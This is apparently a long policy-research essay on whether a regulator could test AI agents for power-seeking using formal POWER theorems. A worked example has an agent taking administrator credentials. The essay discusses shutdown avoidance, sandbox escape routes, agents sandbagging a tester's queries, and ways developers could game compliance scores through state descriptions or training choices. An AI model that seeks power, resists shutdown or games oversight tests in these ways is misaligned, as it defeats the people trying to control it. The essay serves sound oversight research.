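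Thorstad's other main objection, "premise shifting", is that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument for catastrophic risk needs. That argument requires that many intelligent agents would pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. Thorstad observes that most people find money useful, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An agent might likewise value its options without sacrificing everything else to keep them.

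Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They present this as an extrapolation from their results and say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers other agents. Thorstad adds, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Thorstad had also noted in 2024 that an agent that regarded shutdown as best could seek power in the formal sense by shutting itself down. The POWER figures calculated for an agent that wants only to be shut down, 1 for shutdown and 0 for the credentials, are an example.

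The premise-shifting objection weakens a ban on power-seeking less than it weakens the argument for catastrophe, because the Beijing rule applies long before anyone loses control of the world. But it does affect what a test could count as a violation. The rule forbids an agent from increasing its power, and an agent that avoids shutdown only keeps the power it already has. A regulator who wants to forbid resistance to shutdown would do better to write a separate rule.

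### A precautionary rule

Defenders of the theorems can reply that regulators often have to act before they know an agent's goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses random goals to represent this ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about a goal has no reason to expect higher rewards in one state than another, so they should treat every permutation of rewards across states as equally likely. If power is useful for most goals, nobody should be extremely confident before deployment that a new agent will not pursue it.

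The argument also depends on the premises that an intelligent agent may have almost any goal and that developers cannot easily verify which goal their training has produced. Tarsney is unsure about the second premise and does not defend the whole argument for catastrophic risk.

Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some members of an orbit are more likely to arise than others. They add that it may still be hard to specify a goal that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. A developer can therefore answer the precautionary argument with good evidence about an agent's goals, but not with good intentions alone.

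Such an argument supports imposing access rules on developers and operators before deployment. Banks require two signatures on large payments without accusing any employee of theft. Similarly, a regulator could require a developer to withhold administrator credentials from an agent, or to have a person approve each use, unless the developer can show that the agent will not misuse them. This fits the Beijing signatories' wish to put the burden of proof on developers. A developer who granted the credentials without the required evidence would be in breach even if the agent never used them. The tendency would justify the restriction, but not a finding that the agent had sought power.

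A precautionary rule can cover agents that are not perfectly optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many such agents. The rule still needs a way to choose its targets. Tarsney proves that no suitable notion of power can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals, so in many situations the tendency gives no basis for prediction. It is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, but most agents on the market do tasks such as answering email or writing code.

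Corollary 6.14 applies to almost any far-sighted optimal agent that an operator can switch off, if the model represents shutdown as one final state. A chess program and an agent that manages a power grid could both meet its conditions. A regulator who restricted every system with the tendency would restrict nearly all of them. To single out the power grid agent, the regulator would have to compare how much POWER each system could gain, which requires someone to choose a reward distribution.

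## Choosing which goals to average over

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a reward distribution by proving theorems about whole orbits of distributions. But a regulator who scores agents by POWER must name one distribution in the rule, because a compliance test has to return one result for each agent.

### How the choice changes the score

In the credentials example, shutdown leads to one end state, the ordinary account to two and the credentials to five. With independent, uniform rewards, the credentials give the agent 1/6 more POWER than the account.

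Suppose instead that the agent values exactly one of the eight end states, and that each is equally likely to be that state. The valued state has reward 1 and the rest have 0. An option's POWER is then the probability that it includes the valued state: 1/8 for shutdown, 2/8 for the account and 5/8 for the credentials. The gain from the credentials rises to 0.375.

Now suppose one end state has reward 0 and the rest have reward 1. The agent can always avoid the bad state with either the account or the credentials, so both options have a POWER of 1 and the credentials give no additional POWER.

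| Rewards of the eight end states | Shutdown | Ordinary account | Credentials | Gain from the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One has 1, the rest 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Two have 1, the rest 0 | 0.250 | 0.464 | 0.893 | 0.429 |
| Independent, uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| One has 0, the rest 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four distributions are symmetric, which means that swapping the rewards of any two end states leaves the probabilities unchanged. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain under a symmetric distribution can be anything from 0 to 3/7 (0.429). A regulator who set the limit at 0.2 would fail the agent under the first two distributions and pass it under the other two, although the agent did the same thing on the same computers.

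Requiring independent rewards narrows the range only a little. If each state has reward 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others, the gain is

(1 − p)² − (1 − p)⁵

This is 0.33 at p = 0.26 and 0.01 at p = 0.9. The theorems prove that the gain is not negative for rewards of this kind, but they do not determine how large it is. Without symmetry, the gain can be negative, for example if the agent values only the ordinary account's end states.

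### Four ways to rank situations without choosing a distribution

Tarsney examines how much can be said about power with almost no knowledge of an agent's goals. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its goal comes from a distribution that is symmetric, excludes no goal in advance, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. He does not assume that rewards are uniform or independent, because ignorance about a goal does not justify either assumption.

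Tarsney describes a situation by the lotteries an agent could bring about from it, where a lottery is a list of final outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and he defines "wider" in four ways.

| Relation | Situation A gives more power than B if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose A |
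| Interiority | A offers every lottery in B and also every slight variation on it | chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after someone relabels the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after someone relabels the outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

Inclusion describes an agent that gains a new ability and keeps all its old ones. This can't make the agent worse at pursuing any goal, so its POWER is at least as high as before under any distribution over goals, symmetric or not. Interiority is a stronger condition than inclusion. Tarsney's examples of it are money, energy and computing capacity, to the extent that they raise an agent's chance of success at whatever it attempts.

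The credentials satisfy only permuted inclusion. Two of the five machines with credentials can stand in for the ordinary account's end states after relabelling, but the credentials do not give access to those end states themselves.

Permuted inclusion does not always make the wider option more popular. In Tarsney's counterexample, one option is a fixed lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other option lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the fixed lottery into (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), so the other option contains a relabelled copy of it and one more lottery. But every agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the fixed lottery, and every agent with the opposite preference takes the other option. Random agents therefore split evenly, because the extra lottery helps only agents that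 would have picked that option anyway.

### Why no complete ranking works

Many pairs of situations stand in none of these four relations. This is unavoidable, because no ranking that covers every pair can match the choices of random agents under all the distributions Tarsney allows (his proposition 5).

With ten outcomes, his proof works like drawing from a hat that holds ten slips, each with a different name. An agent may be able to remove one slip before the draw, or to add two more slips for one name. Removing a slip gives each remaining name a probability of 1/9. Adding two slips gives the favoured name a probability of 3/12 and every other name 1/12.

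An agent that dislikes one name and is equally happy with the other nine prefers to remove a slip, because this guarantees a good result, worth 1, while adding slips gives an expected value of only 11/12. An agent that wants one particular name prefers to add slips, because this gives an expected value of 3/12, compared with 1/9 for removing one.

Both kinds of goal can come from a symmetric distribution. A complete ranking must put one power above the other or declare them equal, and whichever it does, nearly all random agents will contradict it under some distribution. (The two distributions in the example exclude most goals, which Tarsney does not allow, but distributions that he does allow can come as close to them as anyone likes.)

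If the agent cares only about the result of the draw, POWER with uniform rewards is 0.568 for adding slips and 0.545 for removing one. Tarsney also considers a measure that looks more neutral, which averages the highest probability the agent could give each possible set of outcomes. This measure is also higher for adding slips, at 0.583 compared with 0.555. Both measures are well defined and their values are easy to reproduce, but neither predicts what an agent with an unknown goal will choose.

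A regulator who only wants to measure an action's effect can accept that, because such a test does not have to predict anything. A complete ranking is also convenient because it always produces a verdict. However, the regulator can no longer defend the ranking by saying that agents in general would choose the higher-ranked option, and needs another reason for preferring one distribution.

### Gallow's limited biases

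Random sampling may support even less than Tarsney's positive results suggest. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that every possible outcome has the same expected desirability, that each outcome's possible values are spread symmetrically around that average, and that the outcomes' values are independent of one another. Independent, uniform rewards meet these conditions, but the distribution with a single valued state fails the independence condition, because finding that state shows that all the others are worth 0.

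Under these conditions, when an agent makes a single choice between two options, sampled goals are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the options are. But with three or more options, or a series of decisions, Gallow finds that agents are biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards preserving their present desires, and towards having more choices later.

The bias against options that leave more to chance is modest. An option with one sure outcome can be very good or very bad for a given goal, while the value of an option with many possible outcomes is an average that usually lands near the middle. The sure option is therefore more often the best or the worst of three or more. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the probabilities of being chosen are 38, 33 and 29 percent. Gallow also proves that each option has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen when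 there are three options, and at least 12.5 percent when there are four, as long as the agent may care about the choice itself as well as its results.

The bias towards later choices fits the credentials example, where the best of five states usually beats the best of two. But the same bias can work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six but offers the same choice again if it survives. If the agent's goals are sampled from a normal distribution and it settles on a complete plan at the start, it is much more likely to begin by playing, because far more of the possible plans begin that way.

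Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Tarsney treats survival as a case of inclusion because he assumes, as an idealisation, that a living agent could do nothing and so bring about the same lottery as if someone had destroyed it. Gallow lets the agent care about the difference between being idle and being destroyed, so these are separate outcomes whose values are sampled separately. Tarsney's approach seems more suitable for a rule about power, because the public needs protection from what an agent can do to the world, whatever the agent thinks of being switched off. Under either approach, the regulator has to state what counts as an outcome before choosing a distribution over goals.

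Thorstad takes Gallow's result to mean that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a problematic sense without substantive assumptions about their nature and motivation. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to do without sampled goals. If an agent's goal takes time to achieve, people might switch the agent off or change the goal first. The agent therefore has some reason to weaken human control, provided that it regards its goal as settled, sees no value in being corrected and does not have a goal that itself depends on the overseers' welfare. Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its size, is not enough to make a prediction. It is not enough to score a compliance test either, because the score must have a size that can be compared with a threshold.

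### Four distributions a regulator could fix

A regulator who wants a score must choose a distribution over goals. The main candidates are a uniform distribution over reward functions, a distribution that favours simple goals, a sample of what users ask for, and goals inferred from the agent's training.

| Distribution | Who chooses it | What an auditor can check | How a developer could game it |
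|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rewards | The regulator, once and in public | Everything, including the random draws | Not through the goals, only through the list of states |
| Simplicity-weighted goals | Whoever designs the language that describes goals | The length of each description, if the language is fixed | By lobbying for a convenient vocabulary |
| Real user requests | The developer, who holds the logs | The logs, but not how someone turned each request into rewards | By selecting the customers, the period or the requests |
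| Goals inferred from training | Whoever chooses the method of inference | The training data and the reward code, but not the goal the agent learned | By choosing a favourable method, or leaving revealing situations out of training |

**Uniform rewards** have some claim to neutrality because, as Turner and colleagues point out, they form the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one possible for rewards between 0 and 1. But Tarsney's other symmetric distributions treat the states just as equally. Uniform sampling also gives unrelated rewards to states that hardly differ, such as two moments at which an agent is doing the same job on the same machine, and few real goals do that.

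Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, faced a similar choice when they designed a measure of human power for AI systems to promote. They do not try to learn what people want, because human preferences change and observers cannot identify them uniquely. Instead, a goal is any event from a broad list, where an event means reaching one of a set of states. The formula is

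W = log₂ Σ Vᶻ

Here V is the probability that the person can achieve a given goal, the sum runs over all the goals on the list, and z is a number above 1 that gives reliable control more weight than gambles. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits of power.

For an ideal agent in the credentials example, with one goal for each end state, this gives 0 bits for shutdown, 1 for the account and 2.32 for the credentials. Before the logarithm, the sums are 1, 2 and 5, which are eight times the POWER figures for a single valued state. In this case, counting goals amounts to choosing the distribution in the first row of the table, so it doesn't avoid the choice of a distribution, and someone also has to draw up the list of goals.

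**Simplicity weighting** would give more probability to goals with short descriptions, typically halving it for every extra bit. People tend to state goals briefly, and training might favour simple goals too. But the length of a description depends on the language used. Suppose the agent values one end state, and a goal about a machine with credentials takes three more bits to describe than a goal about shutdown or the ordinary account. Each credentials goal is then an eighth as likely as each of the others, and the gain from the credentials falls from 0.375 to −0.38. With a different vocabulary, the gain could be positive again. The regulator cannot avoid this problem by asking for the shortest possible description in a general programming language, because no program can find that description in every case.

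**Real user requests** would tie the test to actual use. Suppose a request earns reward 1 in any state where the agent can complete it, and the agent needs the credentials for requests about the other three machines but not the first two. The gain then equals the share of requests that need the credentials, which might be 0.02 for an email assistant and 0.60 for a system administrator's agent.

These figures are meaningful, but a prohibition based on them would penalize the wrong systems. An email assistant that took credentials it had no use for would score low and pass, while the administrator's agent would fail for having the tools its job requires. A regulator could still use the requests alongside uniform rewards. A large gain under uniform rewards and almost none under the requests would indicate power that the job does not require.

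**Goals inferred from training** would do the most to answer Thorstad's objection that the theorems leave out training. But many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including one that gives every state the same reward. Clark describes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that covers all the goals compatible with an agent's training and assumes the agent has learned one of them, without identifying which.

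The missing information matters most for the states a power-seeking test is about. Suppose the agent trained only with the ordinary account, where its best state was worth 0.8, so the records contain nothing about the five states with credentials. Taking the credentials gains 0.03 if the tester fills the gap with uniform rewards, but loses 0.8 if the tester fills it with zeros.

Of the four, only uniform rewards are both fully checkable and outside the developer's control, although any other symmetric distribution that the regulator published would share these advantages. A defender could compare uniform rewards to an official fuel-economy test, which puts every car through the same driving cycle even though no real driver follows it. This is a fair defence of a test that compares agents, but it is less convincing for a red line, because a developer whose agent failed under uniform rewards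 could point to another symmetric distribution under which it would have passed.

### Flagging only what every symmetric distribution supports

The best reply to that developer is a partial rule that flags an action only if it gives at least as much POWER as the alternative under every symmetric distribution, and more under at least one. If the action gives more POWER under some of these distributions and less under others, the test would return no verdict. Nobody could then blame a failed test on the regulator's choice among symmetric distributions.

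This rule works in the credentials example. The gain from taking the credentials is never negative and usually positive, so the rule flags the action. The rule also covers survival, since keeping the ordinary account never gives less POWER than shutdown. Without further conditions, though, it would flag every agent just for continuing to run.

Tarsney notes that free information also never narrows an agent's options, because the agent can still follow any plan it could have followed without it. An agent that read a manual without giving anything up could therefore trigger the rule. Agreement about the direction of a change doesn't show that the change is large enough to matter.

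The opposite difficulty arises whenever an action has a downside. Suppose again that the company shuts the agent down if its attempt to take the credentials fails. If the agent values a single end state, the attempt gives more POWER than the account whenever its chance of success exceeds 25 percent. If the agent dislikes a single end state, the account already guarantees a POWER of 1, so any risk of shutdown makes the attempt worse. The symmetric distributions therefore give conflicting results for every attempt with a chance of success between 25 and 100 percent. Below 25 percent, the attempt lowers POWER under all of them, so the agent does not violate the rule.

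A small tolerance lets a rule flag attempts that are nearly certain to succeed. At a 99 percent chance of success, the attempt's POWER is at most 0.00125 below the account's, so a rule that ignored losses below 0.01 would flag it. At 60 percent, the difference ranges from a loss of 0.064 to a gain of 0.175. A tolerance large enough to cover that loss would have to exceed a third of the gain that the credentials bring under uniform rewards.

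The partial rule is most useful for extreme power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly. For example, if an agent could secure any outcome with 99 percent probability and without delay, its POWER would be within 0.01 of the maximum under every distribution with rewards between 0 and 1. A regulator would not have to decide which goals to average over and could still prohibit a system from reaching such a position.

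Most choices look more like the attempt with a 60 percent chance. Tarsney accepts that most and perhaps all real choices involve trade-offs, with each action closing off something that another would leave open. An email assistant that opens a cloud account spends money and time and risks discovery. In such a case, the partial rule does not settle the question, and the regulator has to instead choose a single distribution and defend it.

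## Modelling the environment the agent acts in

A regulator who has fixed a distribution over goals still needs a model of the agent's environment to compute POWER. Turner and colleagues define the calculation for a finite list of states and actions, with the probability of each transition, and they assume that the agent can see which state it is in. The credentials example meets these requirements because it has only nine states and its author could stipulate them. Someone testing a deployed agent would have to find out the states, actions and transition probabilities, and whether the agent can see which state it is in.

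*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it would be to model the environment of an agent that works inside a company's computer systems. The state of those systems may include the contents of millions of files, service configurations and system logs. Privacy and access rules often prevent copying it for a test. Testing actions on the original is risky because an agent may change shared records or permanently delete them.

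### How the number of states grows

Suppose the tester reduces the environment to 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has administrator rights on a certain machine or whether a particular backup exists. Each fact doubles the number of possible states, so 30 facts give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

The computing time for POWER grows at least in proportion to the number of states. If a computer needs one minute for a maze with 961 states, it needs about 18 hours for an environment described by 20 yes-or-no facts, two years for 30 facts and more than 2,000 years for 40, even if the number of actions stays the same. Drawing 100 random goals instead of 10,000 would reduce the two years to about eight days, but the standard error could then be as large as 0.05, and adding seven more facts would bring the time back above two years.

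A defender could propose estimating POWER with the methods used in game-playing programs, which handle far more positions than anyone could list. The tester would not know how far the estimate was from the true figure, because POWER is an average of optimal values and those programs learn good policies without proving them optimal. The tester could also sensibly leave out facts that make no difference, but someone has to decide which facts those are before the test, and that decision can change the result.

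### Unknown probabilities, hidden information and other people

Even a short list of states needs transition probabilities. When a failed attempt to take the credentials leads to shutdown, for example, the comparison with the ordinary account depends on whether the attempt's chance of success is above one half. A tester needs about 2,400 attempts to estimate that chance to within two percentage points. In a working company, the first few attempts would alert the security staff, so the rest would measure the agent's chance of success when the staff are already on alert.

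The agent may also be wrong about its own chances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines an action's instrumental value relative to a specified model of the environment, and notes that an action judged useful in an inaccurate model may fail. An agent that tries to use expired credentials gains nothing, even if its own model of the company predicts a large gain. Testing the action's effects therefore requires a model of the actual company, but the agent's own model is needed to test its purpose.

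Hidden information makes the standard calculation overstate an agent's power. If the agent holds the credentials but cannot tell the five machines apart, even after logging in, its choice among them is no better than chance. Its expected reward is 1/2, the same as after shutdown. The formula still gives 5/6 because it assumes that the agent sees everything. Turner and colleagues caution that most real-world tasks are only partially observable, and they leave that case to future work.

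A standard fix is to treat the agent's beliefs as the state. A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each situation the agent might be in. But even if the agent is unsure about only one thing, such as whether its credentials still work, the probability it assigns can be any number between 0 and 1. There are then infinitely many states, and the tester has to approximate them.

People are harder to model than machines. If the security staff become more vigilant after each incident, the state has to include what they remember. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoided this difficulty in their two-agent maze by holding the human's policies fixed. Without their rule against sharing a cell, the human's POWER was 0.680 in one position and 0.653 in another. With the rule, the figures were 0.640 and 0.651, so a tester who had left it out would have ranked the two positions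 in the wrong order.

A developer who supplies the model also has an interest in how it represents people. Heitzig and Potham, discussing their own measure of human power, warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, particularly of human behaviour. A developer could likewise assume that staff always notice an intrusion within an hour, which would make nearly every attempt to gain power look hopeless.

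### Shutdown as ten states

A tester who knew every relevant fact about the company would still have to decide how to divide those facts into states. Thorstad shows how much this choice can matter by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that each stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland.

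If Dreamland has ten states in the credentials example, and the agent can stay in any of them as long as it likes, its POWER there is 10/11, or 0.909. This is the expected maximum of ten independent, uniform random rewards. The single shutdown state had a POWER of 1/2, and the credentials have 5/6, or 0.833. According to the formula, an agent that takes the credentials instead of entering Dreamland is therefore seeking less POWER. Six states would have been enough to reverse the order, since 6/7 is more than 5/6. With γ near 1, most goals now also favour Dreamland, which is optimal for 10 goals in 17, while the credentials are optimal for only 5 in 17.

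Thorstad uses the case to pose a dilemma. Defenders of the theorems can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, as if they were one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer but points out that it gives up the counting argument for why agents would find shutdown unattractive.

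The second answer is surely right about sheep. If all ten states always receive the same reward, Dreamland's POWER falls back to 1/2. But if the agent's job is the same on all five machines with credentials, a developer can argue that those states should share a reward too, which would also give the credentials a POWER of 1/2. Whoever writes the test has to decide which differences between states a goal may depend on, because the calculation doesn't determine this.

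### The agent's interface as the standard

In the post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021), Turner argues that modellers can't divide up the world as they please, because the format of the agent's observations, the actions its designers gave it and the rules of its environment together determine the model. Turner considers someone who claims that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is really 5 googolplex different states. If that were true, dying at once would be optimal for most goals, because death would offer so many choices. Turner says the claim is false and that anyone can check it.

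A commenter named Adam objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the interface. Adam also suggested that this choice is limited in practice, because designers want a model simple enough to use and detailed enough to perform well, and most models near that compromise probably give similar results. Turner replied that someone predicting a particular agent's behaviour can look up its interface. Turner also found it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of interface makes little practical difference.

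Turner's answer is good for a scientist studying one agent, but less useful to a regulator, because the developer designs the interface. Two agents could have the same access to the same computers but receive different scores because one gets more detailed observations. A developer could add details to the observations to lower the score.

### The action log

A record of the agent's own actions is one such detail, and it can remove all differences in POWER. A forum commenter who writes as Ofer made this argument to Turner, using the example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, because the blog entries differ.

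If every state offers the same number of actions, and every action has one certain outcome, the states form a tree that branches in the same way everywhere. With independent, identically distributed rewards, all states then have equal POWER, because no branch offers better prospects than any other. If the log has a last entry, the tree is finite, and only states equally far from its end are sure to have equal POWER. Any two actions available in the same state still lead to states with equal POWER, because those states are equally far from the end.

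If every state in the credentials example, including shutdown, offers five actions whose only effect is to be recorded in the log, then shutdown, the ordinary account and the credentials all have a POWER of 5/6 at γ close to 0. They remain equal at every higher γ, so no agent could fail a test based on this model, whatever access it acquired.

Turner replied that such rewards are unnatural. If a goal depends only on the original states, adding a log does not change the optimal behaviour. If every possible log instead gets its own random reward, a goal might reward only one particular sequence of keystrokes. Any sequence of actions is then as easy to reward as any other, so most goals of this kind do not favour power. The goals people give to agents have more structure, and Turner still expected those to favour power. Ofer answered that a log may be a tiny part of the environment, and that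 its presence should not affect what is true of most goals. Ofer also thought that giving more weight to simple goals would have much the same effect as Turner's restriction, because few simple goals depend on a log.

Turner also objected that the log is a special assumption, because it must keep recording the agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent, which an ordinary security camera could not do. Ofer suggested imagining a robot shut in a box instead. A recorder can still register the robot's movements, but the robot has lost nearly all its influence on the world outside. Ofer added that some environments contain a log without anyone installing one. If the world is deterministic and reversible, its present state is enough to work out everything the agent has done, except where two actions had exactly the same effect.

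Turner is right that a log nobody reads does not change what sensible agents do. But this reply requires goals to depend on some features of a state and not on others, so it does not apply to a test that gives every state its own random reward. To use it, the regulator would have to publish a list of the features that count, which in practice means choosing the states.

A language-model agent normally receives a log of its own earlier actions as part of its input, so by Turner's standard the log belongs to the state. Ofer raised the case of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser. Turner agreed that POWER is then the same in every state and that optimal policies have no particular tendency. A tester who treated the chatbot's interface as the whole environment would therefore find no power-seeking. In Turner's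 view, the differences return once the model includes the possibility of shutdown or the resources the agent could gain outside the conversation.

### Two defensible models with opposite verdicts

A developer who wants to pass can do so with something less odd than Dreamland. For example, if the agent works on five projects, the developer's model could record which project is open as well as which machine the agent is using. The table compares three descriptions of the same computers. In each, rewards are independent and uniform, and any two states under the same option are one step apart.

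| What a state records | POWER of the ordinary account | POWER of the credentials | Gain from the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and access | 2/3 (0.667) | 5/6 (0.833) | 0.167 |
| The same, plus the open project | 10/11 (0.909) | 25/26 (0.962) | 0.052 |
| The same, but with projects only under the ordinary account | 10/11 (0.909) | 5/6 (0.833) | −0.076 |

If the limit is a gain of 0.1, a regulator using the first description would fail the agent, while a developer using the second would pass it. The second description is more accurate and treats both options alike, so it is hard to dismiss as a trick. But adding this kind of detail pushes both figures towards 1, and enough of it brings the gain below any limit.

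The third description reverses the order of the two options. A developer could defend it too, by saying that the agent does all its project work under the ordinary account and uses the credentials only for maintenance. Both sides could run the same program with the same γ, rule for drawing rewards and seed, and a court would still have to decide which description of the company was right.

### A state description fixed by the regulator

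The regulator can end this dispute by prescribing how to describe the agent's environment. An official template might list the machines an agent can reach, its level of access on each, and whether it can spend money. Ten yes-or-no entries give 1,024 possible states, only slightly more than in Harris's largest maze. Two laboratories that filled in the template from the same records would get the same score.

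The size of the categories would still be arbitrary. Suppose an agent's budget rises from $1,000 to $10,000, and it may spend any part of the money and keep the rest. If the template counts money in steps of $1,000, the agent has 2 possible final balances before the increase and 11 after it, and its POWER rises by 0.25. In steps of $100, it has 11 possible balances before and 101 after, and its POWER rises by 0.07. A regulator could publish either template, but would have to set the limit to suit the one it chose.

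Developers can also see from a fixed template what it leaves out. If the template covers machines and money but not influence over employees, an agent can persuade an administrator to act on its behalf without changing its score. Each entry added to close such a gap doubles the number of states. A template is therefore better suited to comparing similar agents in a familiar kind of workplace than to enforcing a prohibition meant to apply everywhere.

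### Learned world models

A tester could train a model of the environment instead of writing one by hand. A trained world model predicts what will follow from an action, usually after learning from many recorded examples. Its errors accumulate when each prediction builds on the last. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a bound on the gap between predicted and actual reward that grows linearly with both the number of steps and the error per step. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of error, a 100-step prediction contains at least one error 63 percent of the time. Long predictions matter because, at γ = 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away still make up 37 percent of the weight in POWER.

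Planning makes such errors worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a planner can exploit a model's mistakes and assign a high value to plans that would fail in reality. Calculating POWER is especially vulnerable to this because it requires finding the best plan for each of thousands of goals. If the learned model wrongly includes a third machine under the ordinary account, the account's POWER rises from 0.667 to 0.75, and the gain from the credentials falls by half. Predicting fewer steps ahead limits the effect of model errors, but it also misses advantages that take time to appear, such as trapping the human in Harris and Suo's maze.

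Li and colleagues reduce the errors by letting the simulator query the real system. Before it predicts the result of an action, the simulator looks up files, records and logs with read-only tools, using each answer to choose the next query. They prove that choosing queries this way can greatly reduce the number needed. If the relevant fact lies at the end of a chain of five steps with ten possibilities at each, six queries are enough, while a simulator that must choose all its queries in advance may need tens of thousands.

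In the experiments, agents used the simulator to try out several plans and pick one. Averaged over all settings, they completed 40 percentage points more tasks than agents whose simulator worked from a single prompt. They also completed 12 points more than agents with a trained world model, in the settings where the researchers had one to compare. Success still varied widely between settings. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and sixteen candidate plans, the agents completed 86 percent of a set of airline customer-service tasks but only 23 percent of office tasks that involved three applications. These rates depend on the agent's skill as well as the simulator's accuracy, so they don't measure how often the simulator's predictions were right.

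This method suits a tester who wants to know what one proposed action would do. Calculating POWER requires much more information, because it covers every state the agent could reach, including states that have never occurred and that no file describes. The tester also cannot learn from read-only queries how the security staff will react next month.

Another possible source is the agent itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that a tester can recover this model from the agent's choices. The tester offers the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways, for example by having an action succeed at most k times in a series of attempts or by having it succeed more than k times. The agent's first move shows which it has the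 better chance of achieving. By varying k, the tester finds the point at which the agent switches, and from that the probability of success. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with an ideal agent. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a tester can estimate a true probability of 0.6 to within 0.073. That would be enough to show that an attempt to take the credentials is more likely to succeed than fail.

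The proof assumes that every state is reachable from every other. This excludes the credentials example, as well as permanent shutdown and other irreversible steps, which matter most for a rule on power. The recovered model may also miss an unlikely escape route altogether, because for a transition with a probability of 0.001, the possible error at the same n and δ is nearly five times that probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe, but still assumes a finite environment without irreversible steps. Both theorems also assume that the agent does nearly as well as it can, so they do not cover an agent that answers the tester's questions badly on purpose. Methods that estimate an agent's influence directly from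 recorded behaviour avoid some of these assumptions, but they do not measure POWER.

### Sandboxes and listed permissions

The calculation is most likely to work in a closed setting such as a sandbox, an isolated computer system built by the tester. The tester knows which states exist because they created them. The software's rules supply the transition probabilities, and where they do not, the tester can estimate them by resetting the system and repeating an attempt 2,400 times without alerting anyone. The tester can also show the agent its complete list of permissions and can leave other people out of the sandbox.

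A tester could use POWER scores to compare two sets of permissions before a company grants either to an agent. Each set would have to stay fixed for the whole run, because POWER barely registers reversible gains. Gladstone AI's POWERplay or a similar program could do the calculation today for a model with about a thousand states. A regulator could ask developers to submit the list of permissions in a standard format, then recompute the score from that list.

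Some systems outside the laboratory are nearly as closed. A warehouse robot with a few hundred positions and a fixed set of commands might fit such a model, as might an agent that can only approve, reject or forward invoices. In both cases, the operator can list what the agent can do, and the engineering documents already contain much of that list.

A sandbox model includes only the moves its builder has thought of. If the isolation has a flaw, the escape route is not among the model's transitions, so the calculation gives it no weight. The UK institute's nineteen incidents happened during tests but involved real systems and people. A regulator can therefore use a sandbox score to measure how much power a list of permissions confers only as long as the isolation holds. The regulator has to check the isolation separately, by having people try to break it.

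## Testing agents that are not optimal

Even in a sandbox where the tester has listed every state, POWER measures what an optimal agent could achieve, because its definition uses the optimal value of each state. The theorems likewise describe which actions optimal policies tend to take. Turner and colleagues caution that in complex environments, even learned policies with superhuman performance are rarely optimal. For a real agent, the POWER score may therefore be wrong, and the agent may not show the tendencies the theorems describe.

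### What an ideal agent knows

An optimal policy exploits every fact about the environment, including those no real agent could know. In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, some policy leads a person to pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win.

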